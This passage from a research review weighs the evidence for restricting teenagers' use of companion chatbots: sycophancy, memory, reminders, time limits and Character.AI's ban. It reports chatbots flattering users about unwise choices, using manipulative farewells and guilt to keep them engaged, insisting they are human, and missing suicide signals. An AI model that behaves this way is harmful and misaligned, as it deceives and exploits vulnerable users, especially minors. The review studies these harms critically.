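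The result is good evidence against a large effect in adults, but the trial could have missed a small one. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has a good chance of detecting a difference of around a fifth of a standard deviation but will often miss anything smaller. The trial also did not include an animated face, so it cannot show whether a plainer face would help.

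### Why heavy use does not show cause

Fang and colleagues found a clearer pattern in how much participants chose to use the chatbot. Whichever version they had, those who used it more ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, with more problematic use. This does not show that the extra use harmed them, because the study randomly assigned only the voice and the type of conversation, not the amount of use. Heavier users may have differed from the others in many ways.

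Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup during a trial. They become lonelier, and they also start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of 5. At the end, the heavy users will be lonelier than the light users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the breakups happened later. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, adults who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more, so loneliness probably explains some of the heavy use.

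The link between heavy use and dependence or problematic use is also partly a result of how these are measured. Someone who cannot stop using a chatbot will tend to use it a lot, so heavy use is a symptom of the problem as well as a possible cause.

The extra use could still be harmful. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, reports the French experiment in which people who talked to chatbots became lonelier. The experiment avoided the problem by randomly assigning use itself, but participants chose their own tools, so it cannot show whether a plainer or less agreeable chatbot would have been better for them. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. If so, changing the chatbot's voice would do little, but making it less ready to agree with a grievance might help.

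### Less sycophancy

A teenager used to constant agreement from a chatbot may find friends less understanding. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in five experiments with US adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The longest experiment involved 1,364 people and lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot.

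Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, while the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides. The researchers used a second pass to remove any validation from the neutral replies, because the model tends to affirm people even without being told to.

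After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and no larger in people with weak social ties. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their mood was no different.

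Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot made participants feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. Participants felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign how understood participants felt, so something else about the sycophantic chatbot could be responsible.

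Another of the experiments suggests how flattery might keep a teenager from confiding in someone. The researchers asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make the other person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. The researchers did not follow up to see whether they talked to the person anyway.

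Cutting flattery does not necessarily make a chatbot less useful, because people rated the sycophantic and neutral versions about equally for practical advice. But it would probably make the chatbot less popular. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, usually because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. So a setting that lets teenagers choose a more critical chatbot is unlikely to change much unless it is on by default.

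### No long-term memory

California's and New York's laws limit memory partly because it can make a chatbot seem to know and care about the user. Kirk and colleagues tested this idea by randomly giving some participants a chatbot that could access previous conversations. These participants rated the chatbot's memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for a chatbot without access.

The chatbot's memory had little effect. It made the chatbot seem about 3 points more like a friend and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious. It did not make the chatbot more engaging, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Most of its effects on attachment were also too small to detect.

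One reason may be that a chatbot can seem to know someone without having a memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version thought it was much more personalised than those with a cold one did. In the three-week sycophancy experiment, participants felt increasingly understood even though the researchers erased the chat history after every conversation. Turning memory off may therefore achieve little if the chatbot's affectionate style stays the same.

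The results may not apply to longer relationships. Participants in Kirk's trial had about 20 short conversations, whereas some teenagers on Character.AI have developed a story with the same character for months. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users delete memories or start over, and using memory to provide continuity but not to create dependence. They base this advice on what teenagers wrote on Reddit and have not tested it.

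### The dispute over reminders

Supporters of reminding users that a chatbot is not human think people become attached partly because they forget this. New York already requires such reminders at least every three hours, and they must also state that the chatbot cannot feel human emotion. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may not work and could hurt isolated people.

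UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companions were artificial and became attached anyway. If users already know this, a reminder gives them no new information. This argument is convincing for an adult who deliberately seeks out an artificial partner, but less so for a 10-year-old, or for anyone whose chatbot has insisted that it is human. Beliefs can also change over time. In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people somewhat more likely to think that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect.

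People can also know that a chatbot isn't human without thinking about it during a conversation. A reminder might work by interrupting an absorbing conversation, but if so, a message about the time could work just as well as one saying that the chatbot isn't human.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders that a chatbot is not human could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or spread gossip at school, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder might therefore make the chatbot seem safer, lead the user to disclose more and deepen the bond. They have evidence for the individual steps but not for the whole sequence. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment that suggests people instead open up less to a chatbot presented as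 a machine. The experiment had only 22 participants and used short online conversations, so it is weak evidence for either side.

The two researchers also worry that reminding people a chatbot is artificial could distress them. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that people can get real support from a chatbot and still feel sad that it is artificial. Someone with nobody else to talk to may feel more alone after a reminder. The researchers fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they note that one young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot. That message is evidence of a powerful attachment, but it does not show that a reminder played any part.

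The case for reminders is that they cost little, are true, and may correct a false belief before a relationship forms. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may sometimes be useful, particularly in less emotional conversations. Their objection is strongest against a fixed timetable. A message every three hours mainly reaches people who have long sessions, and it may arrive while one of them is describing a crisis. A company could show the message at the start and hold back later ones while a user is distressed, but New York's timetable doesn't allow for this.

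An experiment could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning some companion users to receive reminders for several weeks and measuring users' attachment and distress. It would need to include enough isolated people to analyze their results separately. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Kim and colleagues' comparison is not a substitute because their two chatbots differed in several ways at once. Without that experiment, there is little reason to expect either large benefits or widespread harm from reminders.

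### No notifications or appeals to stay

Notifications bring users back when they are not thinking about the chatbot, and emotional appeals keep them from leaving. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns about bots that seem to need daily attention or offer new abilities to people who use them more often. Users may then feel obliged to look after the bot. The paper cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence. But the researchers recruited participants from social media groups for companion users, and the survey did not separate the effect of notifications from everything else the app does.

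The evidence on chatbots' appeals to stay is better. De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative farewells on adults, and a ban should remove most of the extra engagement these farewells cause. Users would lose little, since they did not stay out of enjoyment. But sending a few more messages before leaving is not dependence, and the experiments did not measure whether people came back the next day. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that chatbots let conversations end naturally and never act jealous or abandoned, which might spare some teenagers the guilt they describe.

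Habits can also form without any emotional language. De Freitas reports that in a follow-up four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Some word games offer a new puzzle every day, which gives people a reason to return without any message about missing them. If a chatbot's daily rewards and notifications work the same way, a company could make the chatbot's language neutral and still have users who find it hard to stop.

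A company could easily test notifications by turning them off for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' use, sleep and mood a month later.

### Prompts towards people

A chatbot can also suggest that a teenager talk to a friend or relative. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* applies *power-dependence theory* to chatbots, which gives a reason this might help. According to this sociological theory, people depend more on a source of something they need when they have fewer alternatives. A girl with three friends to call after a bad day should therefore depend less on a chatbot than a girl with none.

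A chatbot's prompt to talk to someone can remind a teenager of a friend they have overlooked, but it cannot help much if they have no friends or have just fallen out with them. In a trial described by UBC, first-year students became less lonely after texting a fellow student. The trial supports contact with people but not prompts to seek it, because the researchers gave each student a partner. When a chatbot says "talk to someone you trust", the teenager still has the difficult task of finding that person.

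Prompts may also come too late in a conversation, after a sycophantic chatbot has made people feel that they have already talked enough. A chatbot could instead help a teenager decide whom to ask and what to say, then end the conversation. Researchers would need to find out whether the teenager contacted the person and whether the person helped.

### Restrictions for everyone or for those at risk

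California and New York apply their restrictions to minors as a group, but a company could instead reserve some of them for users who show signs of trouble. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, after excluding pure role-play. It found behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or having difficulty leaving, in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm in only 10.5%.

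If companies restricted every user who showed one such behaviour, they would restrict many people with no visible problem. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on repeated and combined signs, with stronger measures as the signs accumulate. This would spare a teenager who likes an affectionate character in a story, but it would leave others unprotected until a pattern had developed. A transcript shows harm only if the user mentions it, so the true rate of harm could be higher than 10.5%. People who donate their conversations may also not be typical users.

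### How strong the evidence is for each restriction

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) graded the evidence in 58 sources on such chatbots, distinguishing stronger, moderate and preliminary support from proposals that still need testing. The table below uses a similar scale. "Moderate" means several studies agree but have important limits, "preliminary" means the evidence comes from a single study or research team, and "indirect" means the case rests on theory or on studies of something else. The grades describe the quality of the evidence, which can be moderate even when the effect is small or absent.

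None of the restrictions has the top grade. The long trials enrolled only adults, so applying their findings on use, dependence and clinical harm to teenagers requires inference. Only one of these restrictions, less emotional language, has been tested in an experiment with adolescents, and that experiment measured only their impressions. The last column covers symptoms such as depression and anxiety because none of the trials was designed to measure effects on self-harm or suicide.

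| Restriction | Evidence | How the chatbot seems | Use | Dependence | Clinical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less emotional language | Moderate | Less human and less close | Less desire for AI companionship later | Less sadness at parting, slightly less reliance | No detectable change in symptoms |
| Plainer voice | Preliminary | Not established | No detectable change in problematic use | No detectable change | Not established |
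| Plainer face | Indirect | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reminders that it is not human | Indirect | Untested | Untested | Disputed, could fall or rise | Untested, with possible distress in isolated users |
| No long-term memory | Preliminary | Slightly less like a friend | Not established | Mostly no detectable change | No detectable change in symptoms |
| No notifications | Indirect | Untested | Probably fewer returns | Untested | Untested |
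| Less sycophancy | Moderate | Less understanding, about as useful for advice | Less inclination to ask it for advice instead of people | Not established | No detectable change in mood |
| No appeals to stay | Preliminary | Less manipulative | Fewer messages after a goodbye | Untested | Untested |
| Prompts towards people | Indirect | Untested | Untested | Might fall if the user has someone to turn to | Untested |

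## Whether time limits and bans reduce harm

Giving a chatbot a plain style and no memory doesn't stop minors from using it late at night. Companies and governments can restrict how long minors use it, through break reminders, daily limits or parental controls, or they can ban minors altogether. Researchers have hardly tested these measures on companion chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from video games and social media, and from Reddit posts written after a company changed or withdrew a chatbot.

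### Reminders and daily limits

A break reminder leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's figure on how often users stop after a reminder has no comparison group. TikTok's figures have a baseline, and they are discouraging. In 2023, the company gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could override with a passcode. NPR reports in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) that in the company's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A reminder might work better in a chatbot, because a conversation can reach a natural end and a video feed doesn't. It might also work worse if it interrupts a user who is telling a character about a bad day.

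A limit that users cannot override is stronger but affects few of them. OpenAI says teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day, so California's default of two hours would rarely affect them. It would greatly affect someone like the teenager on Reddit who spent 89 hours on Character.AI in a week, or almost 13 hours a day. Limits are meant to help heavy users, but these users also have the most reason to switch to another company's chatbot when their time runs out.

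Time limits do little to change what a chatbot says. The conversations in which the ten bots Clark tested endorsed bad ideas lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so a one-hour limit would not have interrupted any of them. A limit could help more with dangers that grow as a conversation gets longer, such as safeguards that weaken.

Parents can also set limits. OpenAI's parental controls include quiet hours, during which a teenager with a linked account cannot use ChatGPT. Character.AI instead sends parents reports on their child's activity and time spent, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Unlike a law, a parent can take into account whether a particular child is losing sleep, but these controls apply only to families who set them up. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing teenagers whose parents limit their chatbot use with similar teenagers whose parents do not.

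### Curfews and limits on gaming

From November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, estimated that the curfew led adolescents to sleep about a minute and a half longer.

Such a small average can still reflect a useful effect on a few children. If only 5 in 100 had been playing after midnight and each gained half an hour of sleep, the average would also rise by 1.5 minutes. But children could get around the curfew by playing on their phones, which it largely did not cover, or by using a parent's identity number. A chatbot curfew would have the same gaps and, unlike a gaming curfew, could cut off a teenager in distress at 1 a.m. who has nobody else awake to talk to.

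In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change. They defined heavy gaming as more than four hours a day on six days a week. After the rules took effect, an account was 14% more likely to show heavy gaming in a given week.

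The data did not identify which accounts belonged to minors, so adults who played more could have masked a fall in children's play. The study also predates China's much stricter 2021 rule, which allows minors one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays. It therefore suggests that a national limit can fail to change overall play, but it is weaker evidence that limits never work on children. Chatbots may be harder to limit than games, because a pupil can use the same assistant for company and for homework.

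### How Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI is the clearest example of a company excluding minors from a companion chatbot. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company first limited minors to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The final phase began in the United States on 24 November, then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

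Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that less than 10% of users reported being under 18 (*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). Those users lost access to the chat but could keep their accounts, so SiliconANGLE (2025) overstated what was known when it reported that about 10% of the site's 20 million users would leave. The true number of minors may have been higher, since some had probably given a false age.

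The company replaced chat with tools for making videos, streams and stories with the same characters. In the Stories feature, users choose how the characters and plot develop, as in an interactive film. This keeps some of the creative play that many young users enjoyed. But users who pick from plot options cannot tell a character about a quarrel at home, so Stories does not replace the comfort that others wanted.

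Character.AI prepared users for the ban. It announced the ban in the app and on Reddit and Discord, and consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely. Users had time to download their chat histories, and the company worked with two support services, Koko and ThroughLine, to direct those at risk to real-world help. It also apologised to teenagers in a letter, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

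### How teenagers reacted and where they went

Some teenagers were very upset when they lost access to the bots. One wrote on Reddit about crying for days, and a 13-year-old told the Journal about losing "the memories I had with these bots". Another had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. These accounts don't show how many users the loss hurt.

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that some children might feel as though a best friend had died. She asked the state's health department to advise parents to watch their children in the following weeks, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than a sudden stop but wanted a slower withdrawal. He also wanted the company to connect distressed children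 with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence.

Nobody seems to have published a study that followed the excluded teenagers. Some may have stayed for Stories, passed as adults or spent more time with people. Others may have moved to a general assistant or another companion app. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users often tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, but that finding comes from a survey of only 58 users, who were not a sample of teenagers.

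Even good data on the teenagers affected by Character.AI's ban would not show what a nationwide ban would do. The company's ban removed one product but left them free to use competitors, so it may have caused less distress and prevented less harm than a law covering every companion chatbot would.

The teenagers who stayed on Character.AI may now lose Stories as well. In October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). It kept the site running and hoped to find a buyer, but said it would close the site if it received no suitable offer (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)).

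### Distress after 30 platform changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how users react to losing a chatbot. It covers 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 cases, a company withdrew a service, character or model. Seven changes reduced how much users could chat or how much of their history they could keep, and five restricted what they could talk about. The rest altered the underlying model, removed a feature or closed one way of reaching the chatbot, such as an iPhone app. Companies made half of the 30 changes at least partly for safety or to comply with rules.

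The researchers found a clear start date and enough Reddit discussion for 19 of the changes. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. They used software to label each post or comment for language suggesting anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a separate word list to measure the emotional tone and intensity of language associated with grief.

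The researchers used an interrupted time-series design, which compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have predicted. In simplified form, their model is:

expected level on day t = baseline + trend × t + background + jump + drift × t

Day 0 is the day of the change, and the last two terms apply only from then on. The jump measures the immediate effect, and the drift shows whether the effect grows or fades. The background term uses posts from three other Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If a frightening news story made people everywhere more anxious that week, this term should account for some of the increase.

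The results are changes in the odds, which are the share of posts with a given kind of language divided by the share without it. When the share is small, a 10% rise in the odds is close to a 10% rise in the share, for example from 2% of posts to 2.2%. The table shows the estimated jump for an average event.

| Language in posts | Change in odds at onset | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
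| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

The interval for suicidal language includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no increase. The increase is still among the findings Do and colleagues report because their rule limits how many reported effects are likely to point in the wrong direction. Grief-related language also became more intense, though that interval also included zero. They did not find a reliable jump in depression or loneliness for the average event.

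The type of change mattered more. The researchers call the loss of a feature that users relied on to maintain a relationship with the chatbot a relational discontinuity. When a change caused such a loss, the jump in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger than for other changes (interval 10% to 91%). The jump for loneliness was 35% larger (3% to 77%). These figures compare two kinds of change, so they do not mean that suicidal language rose by 46% whenever a chatbot disappeared.

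Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or mental health resources. The jump in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger without such help (7% to 108%). This difference seems to have faded, and at the estimated rate it would have disappeared after about ten days.

Character.AI's ban took away open-ended chat but came with notice and some help. These results suggest it might cause distress, but less loneliness than a closure with no support. This remains a prediction because the researchers do not list the 19 events they analyzed, so it is unclear whether the ban was one of them.

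### What the Reddit data cannot show

The study measures how communities wrote, which can change without anyone's health changing. A disruption may bring upset users to Reddit while contented ones stay away, which would raise the share of distressed posts. The software's labels are also not diagnoses. It was trained to recognise suicidal language partly on posts from a forum for people in crisis, so it may misread posts by users of companion chatbots, who often write that a company has "killed" a character.

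The choice of events probably inflates the average. The researchers included a change only if users had completely lost access to their companion or there was evidence of a negative reaction, so they mostly left out changes that users accepted quietly. Dating the events is also difficult. If teenagers became upset when Character.AI announced its ban in October, an analysis that dated the ban to late November would count some of their distress as part of the baseline.

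The posters' ages are unknown. The researchers classified nine of the 30 changes as affecting a vulnerable group, such as children, and found no reliable sign that distress rose more after those changes than after the others. This is weak evidence that teenagers cope as well as adults, because the analysis included only 19 events and adults may have written many of the posts about restrictions on minors.

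### Why early distress does not settle whether a ban helps

Two weeks is long enough to detect an immediate reaction but too short to show whether people end up better or worse off. Many smokers feel irritable for weeks after quitting and are healthier years later. But doctors know that smoking is harmful, whereas nobody has shown that the average teenager is better off without a companion chatbot. The French experiment, in which adults became lonelier after a month of conversations with chatbots, gives some reason to expect that stopping would help, but nobody in it lost a chatbot they were attached to.

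A ban also takes something away from teenagers who already use a chatbot, and most of their distress should come around the time of the change. Children who turn 12 or 13 after the ban never form the attachment, so they don't go through that distress. If companion chatbots do harm over years, a permanent ban could prevent more harm in each new group of children than it caused at the start. If they mostly help, each new group would miss out on that help. Do and colleagues' study cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it covers only existing users.

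Even temporary distress could lead to a fatal suicidal crisis in the first week of a ban, and later benefits to other teenagers would not make up for that death. The evidence therefore supports watching over heavy users when a ban begins, whatever its long-term effects turn out to be.

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media could eventually provide longer-term evidence, but its early results mostly concern whether children kept their accounts. In the first three months, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell by only about ten percentage points. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and one child in ten lost an account, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. Few surveys could detect a change that small, so an unchanged average would not show that leaving social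 media has no effect.

The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Social media connects teenagers with people they know, so a ban may cut them off from friends, while losing a chatbot takes away no human contact. But a teenager may find it easier to leave Instagram if all their friends have to leave too. A chatbot's companionship doesn't depend on whether classmates use it, so a ban covering everyone would not make it less appealing.

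### Designing an ending

If a company has to end these relationships, it may be able to do so less painfully. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 posts by people who had lost or left a chatbot. Those who thought the change could be undone often kept trying to restore the old character. One repeatedly plugged in archived conversations, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who had chosen to leave seemed better able to move on, but they may already have been readier to do so.

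Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for endings:

- **Closure:** the chatbot makes clear that the relationship is ending, and where possible the user decides when.
- **Restoration:** the user has room to mourn but also gets help turning to other parts of life.
- **Practice:** role-play has a visible label and an exit button, and serves as rehearsal for conversations with people.
- **Relatedness:** the chatbot encourages contact with friends and family, for example by helping the user write a message to one of them.

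In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which people already expect to disappear. After a user reaches out to a friend despite feeling anxious, the app suggests it may be time to finish. They also recommend that companies phase out old models gradually, let users export their conversations, and assess the likely emotional effects of a change before making it. Namvarpour and colleagues, who studied teenagers' posts, similarly call for technical and emotional support for leaving.

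Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that these designs are untested. They also found little discussion of measures aimed at minors, so their principles rest mainly on other users' experiences. A touching farewell might help a teenager let go, or it might make the character seem more alive. The adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial mostly coped well with saying goodbye, but they had known the chatbot for only a month and knew from the start when the study would end.

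A company that excludes minors by a fixed date could let teenagers choose which day to leave within the final weeks, write the last scene of a story and save it. Because people who hope for a reversal seem to have trouble moving on, the company should also say plainly that the chat will not return, if that is true.

### Ban, limited access or gradual withdrawal

Supporters of a ban can argue that safeguards are not reliable enough. The chatbots tested by Mock and colleagues failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time, even when prompted to put a teenager's safety first. A ban prevents those failures for the minors it keeps out and stops them from forming new attachments. This argument is stronger for apps built around artificial partners than for general assistants, which teenagers also need for other things.

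The case against a ban is that it removes support along with the danger, and that some teenagers will get around it or move to a service with weaker protections. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the company's decision a good first step but told Nolan that it left in place the features that create emotional dependence, and that these could still affect minors the company mistook for adults.

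Limited access lets teenagers keep using chatbots for creative play and occasional comfort. It would change very little for most of them, which is an advantage if their use is harmless. The gaming and TikTok results give little reason to expect a limit to reduce average use much, but a limit that users cannot override might still help those who stay up all night using a chatbot. Limited access makes sense only if the chatbot is reasonably safe during the permitted time, so its replies have to improve too.

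Gradual withdrawal is a way of introducing a ban, and only existing users need it. An experiment that Do and colleagues cite offers some support for giving them notice. People who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. But a warning is different from a slow reduction in hours, and nobody seems to have compared a four-week withdrawal like Character.AI's with a shorter or longer one.

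A longer withdrawal also means more time with the chatbot. That may be reasonable for a teenager who is attached to a harmless character and needs time to find other company. If the chatbot is encouraging a teenager to self-harm, it is safer to end the conversations at once and make sure that someone stays with the teenager.
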